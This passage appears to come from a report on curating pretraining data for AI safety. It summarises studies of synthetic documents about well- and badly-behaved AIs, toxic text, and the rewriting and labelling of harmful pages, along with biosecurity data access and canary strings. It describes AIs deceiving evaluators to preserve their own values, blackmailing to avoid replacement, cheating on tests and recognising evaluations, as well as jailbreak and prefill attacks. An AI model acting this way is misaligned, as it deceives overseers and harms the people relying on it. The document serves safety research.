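In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's corpus, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They left this data unchanged for one model. For another, they used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines unfavourably. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and they replaced the removed text by repeating other documents.

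The remaining two models were trained on the unchanged data plus the team's synthetic (machine-written) documents, which made up about 1% of their training tokens. One model's documents show an AI behaving badly in a high-stakes choice, and the other's show it behaving well. Each document explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one of the questions after reading a passage from the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, the model being tested has to design the training of its own successor. The aligned answer is to make the successor adopt the goals in the developers' official specification, even if the model's preferences are lost. The misaligned answer is to make the successor loyal to the model's values while making evaluators think it follows the specification.

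The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters on AI safety, and the team wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. When testing the models after post-training, the team told them to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

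| Text about AI | Covered topics, before post-training | Held-out topics, before | Covered topics, after | Held-out topics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They also worked on the held-out topics, so the model had learned more than the right answers to particular scenarios. However, the held-out questions had the same format and dealt with similar risks.

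The results for the other models are harder to interpret. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned answer half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The model with unchanged data also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. The team asked every question with the answers in both orders, so this tendency pushes its score towards 50%. Some of the apparent benefit of removing text about AI may therefore come from a difference in how the models handle multiple-choice questions.

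The evidence of harm is clearer in a version where the team added the bad examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training. That model chose the misaligned answer 74% of the time on covered topics and 68% on held-out ones. Good examples added at the same late stage lowered the rates to about 1%, with less than a tenth as much synthetic text.

All four models went through the same post-training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining behaved better than the one trained on unchanged data. But when the team added the bad examples late, the rate of bad behavior after post-training was 43%, higher than for any model in the table. Two ordinary open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, were trained without these documents and scored 8% and 13% under the same instruction,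 so good results on this test don't require special text about AI.

The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when Tice and colleagues added the good examples throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they added them late. They consider this drop minor, although scores on a school science test fell from 85% to 74% and on a test of physical common sense from 66% to 55%. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

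### A larger model and more realistic tests

In a follow-up using these documents, OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on good examples, another on bad ones, and a third on neither. It then gave all three reasoning training on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training. The reasoning training included reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

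On the questions from the original study, the three models ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on good examples did best. The gaps between them were smaller, though, and all three chose the aligned answer much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The difference mostly disappeared in OpenAI's seven chat tests, which included tests of deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT use, compliance with OpenAI's rules, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model trained on good examples scored about the same as the one trained on bad examples on five of the tests. It did better on blackmail and worse on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both models did at least as well as the model with no added documents on all seven tests.

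OpenAI also tested the models on agentic tasks. Some tasks tested whether the models would secretly break rules, and others whether they would cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

Oddly, stories about badly behaved AIs sometimes helped. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes alignment more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. The documents might also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would be much less reassuring. OpenAI tested neither explanation.

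### Why the results differ

Two months later, Anthropic published a more encouraging result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. With the best mixture, the rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment with a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

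| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI | Kutasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini | Claude Sonnet and Haiku models |
| Documents | AIs making high-stakes choices | A sample of the same documents | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs |
| Amount | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion if added late | 0.34 billion tokens | 14 million tokens in one test, more in others |
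| Later training | Conversations and preferences, including some about safety | Reasoning tasks, with no safety training | Conversations, then reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness |
| Tests | Questions with two answers | Questions, chats and agent tasks | Agent scenarios, questions about values, automated audits |

The amount and timing of the documents probably explain little of the disagreement. In the original study, half a billion tokens added at the end had a large effect, and OpenAI used about two thirds as many. However, OpenAI trained on the documents alone, while Tice and colleagues mixed their late documents with an equal amount of ordinary text.

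The later training is a more likely explanation. Anthropic rewarded its model for harmless behaviour, which reinforced what it had learned from the documents, while OpenAI rewarded its model for good answers to problems that had little to do with the documents. Anthropic's documents also differed from OpenAI's in describing the character of the model being trained. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time on a large model. Anthropic was also testing a method it already uses in its products.

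In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) provide more controlled evidence about the role of later training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter of fairness rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both policies lead to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

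The team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI broke the charter to save money, then repeated the fine-tuning. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But it described and endorsed the charter in conversation as readily as before, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

The result is less surprising than it looks from the percentages, because those 164 examples were the only ones with any evidence about which policy to follow. But real post-training data is likely to contain some examples that conflict with a developer's intentions. Baines and colleagues also found that the type of later training mattered. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points over a control model after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written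 reasoning. They tested few kinds of model and mostly ran each condition once.

Even unrelated training can erase the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked good AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples unrelated to animals. The comparison also favoured the documents because they supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

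### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

Curators have traditionally tried to remove toxic text because it seems likely to teach a model to be abusive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing it can make the model harder to correct. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same text from C4 and added different amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts.

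Their explanation concerns how a model represents ideas internally. Researchers can often associate an idea with a direction in the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers. A model has more ideas than available dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for idea i, with length 1, the team measures its entanglement by its greatest overlap with any other:

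Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i.

An overlap of 0 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and an overlap of 1 means it lies along the same line as another. If a developer steers a model away from toxicity by shifting its activity by an amount a along the toxicity direction vᵢ, the activity also moves by a(vᵢ · vⱼ) along another direction vⱼ. With an overlap of 0.8, a shift of 10 units moves the activity 8 units along the other direction, which may damage unrelated abilities. In experiments with a tiny artificial model, an idea's direction overlapped less with the others when the training data contained more examples of that idea.

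The table compares models trained with no 4chan text to models trained with 10% 4chan text, the proportion that worked best with steering. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how toxic the models' continuations are on the ToxiGen test.

| Correction | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
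| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before correction and less toxic after every kind of correction. Strong steering made it considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. With weak steering, its loss was only 2.65, and it was still less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, which had a loss of 2.88.

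The team also tried an automated jailbreak on 200 harmful requests. With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan text and 46% on the clean model. The difference of 15 requests could easily be due to chance.

This is a reason not to remove all toxic text, but it doesn't mean every corpus should include 4chan. The models were small and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens. C4 is also unusually clean because of its bad-word filter, and most web corpora may already contain enough toxic text for a model to learn the concept of toxicity. Anyone running an open-weight model could also switch off the steering and use the more toxic version.

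### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Developers can also keep the information in harmful text while changing how it is presented. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to score web pages for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote harmful pages to add context and explain the risks. It also used the worst pages to write conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and articles explaining why such requests are wrong.

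In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks a parent about a disturbing picture. The parent explains that lynching was a painful part of American history and connects it to racism. The conversation adds moral context that the original page lacked, but its published opening omits the place and year, so rewriting can lose facts it is meant to preserve.

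The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on these materials and gave them all safety training, after which nearly all of them refused harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary mathematics problems, which can accidentally weaken safety training, and tested them again.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
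| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus labels on harmful text | About 8% |

Training only on safe pages made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful requests. The five-point difference is small for models of this size, but it fits the 4chan result. Most of the improvement came from material that showed the model how to respond to harm.

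To label harmful passages, researchers inserted a special marker at a random 5% of token positions. During generation, a program estimates how likely the model is to produce the marker after each of several possible continuations, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. A model that learned the marker only in post-training complied with about 30% of harmful requests, so learning it during pretraining seems to matter.

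Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same materials to study timing. They trained models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added the rewritten pages and other safety material. They added this material at the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary generation, the models that received it after 20% or 60% were the safest before post-training. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing the material at about 20% worked best.

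When the team used the labels to choose continuations, starting at the beginning usually gave the best results, presumably because the model had more practice with the labels. Against an automated jailbreak, however, starting at 20% or 60% worked better even with this method, so no single starting point is clearly best yet. An earlier start also gives the model more safety material, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity, though the team notes that more material did not consistently make the models safer.

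In *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026), Li, Tang and colleagues at Tsinghua University went further and labelled safe text too. They split each document into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to add a short verdict on whether each passage was safe. Each unsafe verdict is followed by an instruction to stop writing, so the model learns to check its own answers as it produces them.

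Researchers used an artificial world of drugs and their effects to show why removing harmful statements from training data may not stop a model from learning them. In this world, "drug B leads to heart failure" is acceptable, because a patient may need to know about side effects. "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" counts as harmful, because it tells someone how to hurt a person. A model that has learned only the acceptable statement may still work out the harmful one.

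After the team removed the harmful statements, an attacker who supplied the first words of the answer could still obtain harmful information 31% of the time, or 43% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Rewriting the statements as warnings gave higher rates, of 43% and 62%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome reduced both rates almost to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73% to 54%. With the regular verdicts, the rates were 8% and 2%, and accuracy was 75%.

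The team also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with these verdicts. Automated jailbreaks succeeded less often against this model than against an ordinary model or the one from *Safety Pretraining*. The second comparison is rough because the two models had different training data and post-training. The team assumed that attackers could use and fine-tune the model only through its developer's service. Someone with the weights could make it keep writing after an unsafe verdict.

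### What curators can justify

Adding good examples is worth trying because it is cheap and a developer can do it late in training. The examples should probably show an AI's reasons as well as its actions. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on answers that merely avoided bad behaviour in test-like scenarios, the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Answers with more ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas had the same result. A developer should therefore compare synthetic documents with good post-training data before paying for billions of tokens.

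The documents should also demonstrate the behaviour. In the trading-ship experiment, charter documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% on rules missing from the fine-tuning data. The benefit shrank when the documents described those rules without demonstrating them. Fiction alone may not be enough for a small model. Tice and colleagues added a kind AI companion to *Huckleberry Finn* and other old stories, but these stories worked much less well than documents about high-stakes choices.

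There is little reason to remove text about badly behaved AIs from a general corpus. Once the model had good examples, filtering lowered the misaligned rate after post-training only from 9% to 7%. Filtering with a blocklist also removes a large amount of ordinary writing about AI. Filtering is easier to defend for specific technical information that a model could use to avoid detection, such as how developers monitor its reasoning.

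Labelling is the safest choice for a public dataset, because one developer may want to remove a harmful page, another may want to rewrite it, and a researcher may need the original. Curators can publish harm scores in a separate field and leave the text unchanged. The evidence for inserting labels into the training text comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, so whether to insert them is better left to each developer.

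## Which parts of a shared safety dataset should be restricted, and who should decide?

Including a harm score with each document works well for insults and hate speech, which anyone can find online. It is a bad idea for technical knowledge about weapons, because a user could sort the corpus by score to find the most harmful documents. But researchers need examples of what a filter should catch in order to test it, and others can't check their results without seeing some of the same material.

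### What a cleaned corpus gives away

Suppose a team filters a public corpus D and publishes the cleaned version, C. Anyone who already has D can compare the two and recover

removed documents = D − C.

Publishing the filter has much the same effect, since a user can run it on D and keep whatever it rejects. A list of hashes would be a good way to record withdrawn code files, but it would identify the removed documents just as directly.

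A more accurate filter removes fewer harmless documents, which leaves more text for ordinary users, but it also makes a list of the removed documents more useful to an attacker. The *Deep Ignorance* blocklist flagged about 35 million documents in the pretraining data. If 100,000 of them were useful to an attacker (an invented figure), that would be one in 350. If a classifier removed the same 100,000 and only 100,000 others, half the documents on its list would be useful.

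*Deep Ignorance* filtered out only a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge, so it could be what EleutherAI calls "relatively transparent" about its data and results. It released its models and filtering code but withheld the removed documents. This mainly adds work for an attacker, because the pretraining text came from DCLM's public corpus and anyone who reproduced the filter could run it again to recover the documents. At $2 an hour, the 2,900 processor-hours for that run would cost $5,800.

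A team working with truly dangerous text would have to hold back more. One reasonable division would be:

| Part of the project | What an outsider could do with it | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Amount removed, error rates, effects on benchmarks | Judge whether the method works | Public |
| Cleaned corpus | Train on it, or look for the gaps | Public if the original is private or the filter also removed a lot of harmless text |
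| Blocklist | Search the web for the listed terms | Public for broad terms only |
| Trained classifier | Scan new crawls for dangerous pages | Vetted teams |
| Removed documents and labelled dangerous examples | Fine-tune a model on them | Secure computers only |

Casper and colleagues argue that a science of open-weight safety requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. Publishing totals and error rates would carry little risk and supply much of what they find missing from developers' documentation. The removed documents need the strictest controls because they are what an attacker lacks. Maiwald and colleagues restored their protein models cheaply using the missing sequences.

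### Access by application

Many dataset owners already restrict access. On Hugging Face, an owner can require users to share contact details and accept terms before downloading, which creates a record but does little to verify their identity. ImmPort, an American archive of immunology data, has stricter rules for its controlled studies. A researcher must log in through a service that verifies identity (a Gmail account is not enough), name an institution, describe the planned research and sign an agreement. A committee of federal employees then reviews the request.

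The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C) keeps health records from millions of patients in a secure enclave. In *Getting & Managing Data Access*, O'Neil and Deacy describe a separate application for each person and project, and a formal review before any results leave the enclave.

Biologists have also tried giving the decision to an outside body. A team that included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, used AI to create more than 75,000 variants of the DNA codes for hazardous proteins, and the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders missed some of the variants. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the team and the journal *Science* withheld some of the data and software, and a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), decides who has a legitimate need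 for them. Horvitz called this the first such arrangement for a scientific publication. A filtering project could copy this arrangement fairly easily, though managing a corpus that hundreds of teams use is much more work than handling requests for one paper.

### Five levels of biological data

In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed a more general system, called Biosecurity Data Levels, in *Science*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by an overlapping team (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the levels and controls in detail.

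| Level | Data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, logs, download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape diagnosis | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, and evade immunity or treatment | Approval of each use, secure research environment |
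| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Advance screening of users, secure research environment, closer monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. If the training data was highly hazardous, they could train a model there but not export its weights. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing environments have not hosted large training runs. Retraining one *Deep Ignorance* model would take roughly 20,000 processor-hours, so an environment with 80 H100s would have to run them all for more than ten days.

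The US Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and institutional or regional committees would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to another body. Public or private organisations would hold the data in a shared environment. Congress would pay to build it, and user fees would help support it.

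Proponents argue for restricting data as well as models because computing power and code are now easy to get, while new laboratory measurements are expensive and require expertise. Developers could also release open-weight models with less worry if attackers couldn't get the data to fine-tune them. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously.

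The rules would apply only to new data, not to the viral sequences already in public databases. The levels are also based on the assumption that the most dangerous models need functional data, meaning measurements of what a mutation does. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. When some of them fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which SARS-CoV-2 variants escape immunity. Level 1 may therefore be too lightly protected, but stricter controls there would affect far more ordinary research.

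### Cost, delay and unequal access

Secure environments are expensive, and academics get little credit for using them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, raises this problem with a related proposal to restrict biological models. Committees took years to start rewarding open software, and most would not value a restricted release the same way. Somebody would also have to maintain the service for years after the grant ended.

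Delay is a more serious objection during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) applies the proposal to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks others were studying how it binds to human cells, work that might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The *Science* article suggests that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to act before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Automatic exceptions would be faster, but they would release the most sensitive data on a new virus while few people were immune to it.

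Bloomfield and colleagues say that even in normal times, committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to review requests for genetic data, and applicants have little chance of appeal. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) adds that American agencies use incompatible data agreements, and proposes a single tiered system.

*Know your scientist* replies that the burden would be small, because a researcher would make one request through an institution and then carry on as before. N3C, which Bloomfield and colleagues cite as a working example, requires more than that. *Know your scientist* also assumes that people without an institution rarely need such tools. This is plausible for pandemic viruses but not for text corpora, where volunteers and independent researchers do some of the checking.

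Researchers at poorer institutions could lose the most. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports concern that badly designed safeguards would hold back people who depend on open software to study disease. The shared environment would help small laboratories only if fees were low and foreign applicants were considered fairly.

Narrow rules would reduce all three problems. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, criticised a draft NIH policy for treating all data alike regardless of privacy risk, and asked for tiers instead.

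### Incident reports and canary strings

People need to read accounts of AI systems misbehaving and of the tests meant to catch this, but later models may train on these accounts. Kyle O'Brien of *Deep Ignorance* has pointed out that, without filtering, future models will learn from detailed post-mortems of a recent incident involving OpenAI, and that nobody knows how much this would help a misaligned model. A model that has seen a safety test may also recognise it and behave well only during that test.

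An author can publish a document and ask developers not to train on it by including a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that often comes with a sentence explaining the request. Developers can search for the string and delete the documents that contain it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* gives the example of BIG-bench, a collection of tests with a canary in every task.

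An outsider can also use the canary string to check a finished model. The tester compares the probability the model gives the canary with the probabilities it gives 999 random strings of the same form. If the model had never been trained on the canary, the canary would rank as the most probable string in only about one in 1,000 tests. A positive result shows that the string was somewhere in the training data, but it could have come from an article about canaries instead of the dataset. A negative result is even weaker evidence that the dataset was left out, because a developer could delete the string and keep the rest of the page.

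There is little public evidence on whether developers honour canaries, and some of it is discouraging. OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. FineWeb's published steps include no decontamination, so a page with a canary would stay in unless another filter removed it. Some pipelines could also delete the canary but keep the document. C4's rules, for example, delete lines without closing punctuation, which could include a canary on its own line. Builders who want to honour canaries should therefore check the raw page for them before extracting the text.

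Copies, translations and news reports of a marked document usually omit the canary string, and the string doesn't stop a model from finding the page through web search. It also makes marked documents easy to collect for anyone who wants to train on them. Canaries help honest developers avoid training on tests by mistake, but they are not a security measure.

Keeping safety research out of training data also has a drawback, because researchers increasingly rely on models to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas. A model trained without any text about monitoring or deception would probably be worse at helping to study them, but no one seems to have measured how much worse. Tice and colleagues trained a model on data with most text about AI removed, but at 6.9 billion parameters it is too weak to do much research.

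Developers could keep sensitive papers out of pretraining and supply them in the prompt when a trusted researcher needs the model's help. Judging by the *Deep Ignorance* models, this would recover much of the lost ability, though it would probably work less well for ideas that a researcher doesn't know to look up. It therefore makes sense to exclude test questions, their answers and the exact workings of monitors. General accounts of what went wrong are more useful to researchers and harder to keep out.

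### One vetted corpus or several

A single vetted corpus would make experiments easier to compare. *Deep Ignorance*, *Alignment Pretraining* and *Hubble* all used DCLM's corpus, so differences between their results are less likely to come from the underlying web text. Teams could also share the work of ruling out rare dangerous documents, which takes years of reading that few groups could manage alone.

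Mistakes in a shared corpus would affect every model trained on it. If its curators used a filter like C4's word list, all of those models would have the same gap in African American English. The curators would also have to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether to keep offensive historical archives, as GPT-NL's team did.

If everyone trains on one corpus, an attacker also needs to get planted text into only one place. Suppose screening misses a particular planted text 30% of the time. There is then a 30% chance that every model is affected. If the attacker instead has to target three independently screened corpora, the chance that all three contain the text is 0.3³, or 2.7%, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A failure that affects only some models is easier to notice, because researchers can compare models trained on different data.

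Real corpora are less independent than this, since most start from Common Crawl and many use similar classifiers. Three datasets made from the same crawl with the same filter would give little more protection than one.

The best arrangement is probably one fixed reference corpus for experiments and several separately curated corpora for models that people will use. Sharing the reference corpus gives researchers most of the benefit of comparability without requiring anyone to build products on it.

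### Who could do the vetting

EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI know how to build and document a corpus in public, but neither has authority over other people's datasets, and both would sometimes be judging their own work or a rival's. Hugging Face hosts a large share of public data and could enforce access rules on it, but it also makes datasets, and letting it decide what to restrict would concentrate control further. Mozilla Data Collective and OpenWALDO mainly check whether contributors have the right to share their data. AI companies have the strongest classifiers and plenty of computing power, but they also have commercial reasons to keep their filters secret.

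Government bodies are better placed to judge hazards. The UK AI Security Institute worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study, so it has relevant experience but would be reviewing methods it helped develop. It also answers to one government, and other countries may not accept its decisions. NIH has run access committees for years, but Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that a funder can be objective about research it pays for. The Pathogen Data Board they propose would be more independent, but it does not exist and would not cover web text. IBBIS already handles requests for hazardous data, though on a far smaller scale.

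Dividing the work would use these different strengths. An open-data group could build the corpus and publish its methods and error rates. A separate biosecurity body could decide who sees the removed documents, with a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. A third group could test samples without telling the builders which failures it was looking for.

All of them would need a common definition of dangerous information. James Diggans, who heads biosecurity policy at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, called for more formal norms on this in a discussion published by the National Academies. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found clear guidance lacking, so they wrote a framework to help institutions decide what to disclose. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens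 or a wider range of biology. Without agreement on that scope, two careful reviewers could reach opposite decisions about the same virology paper.
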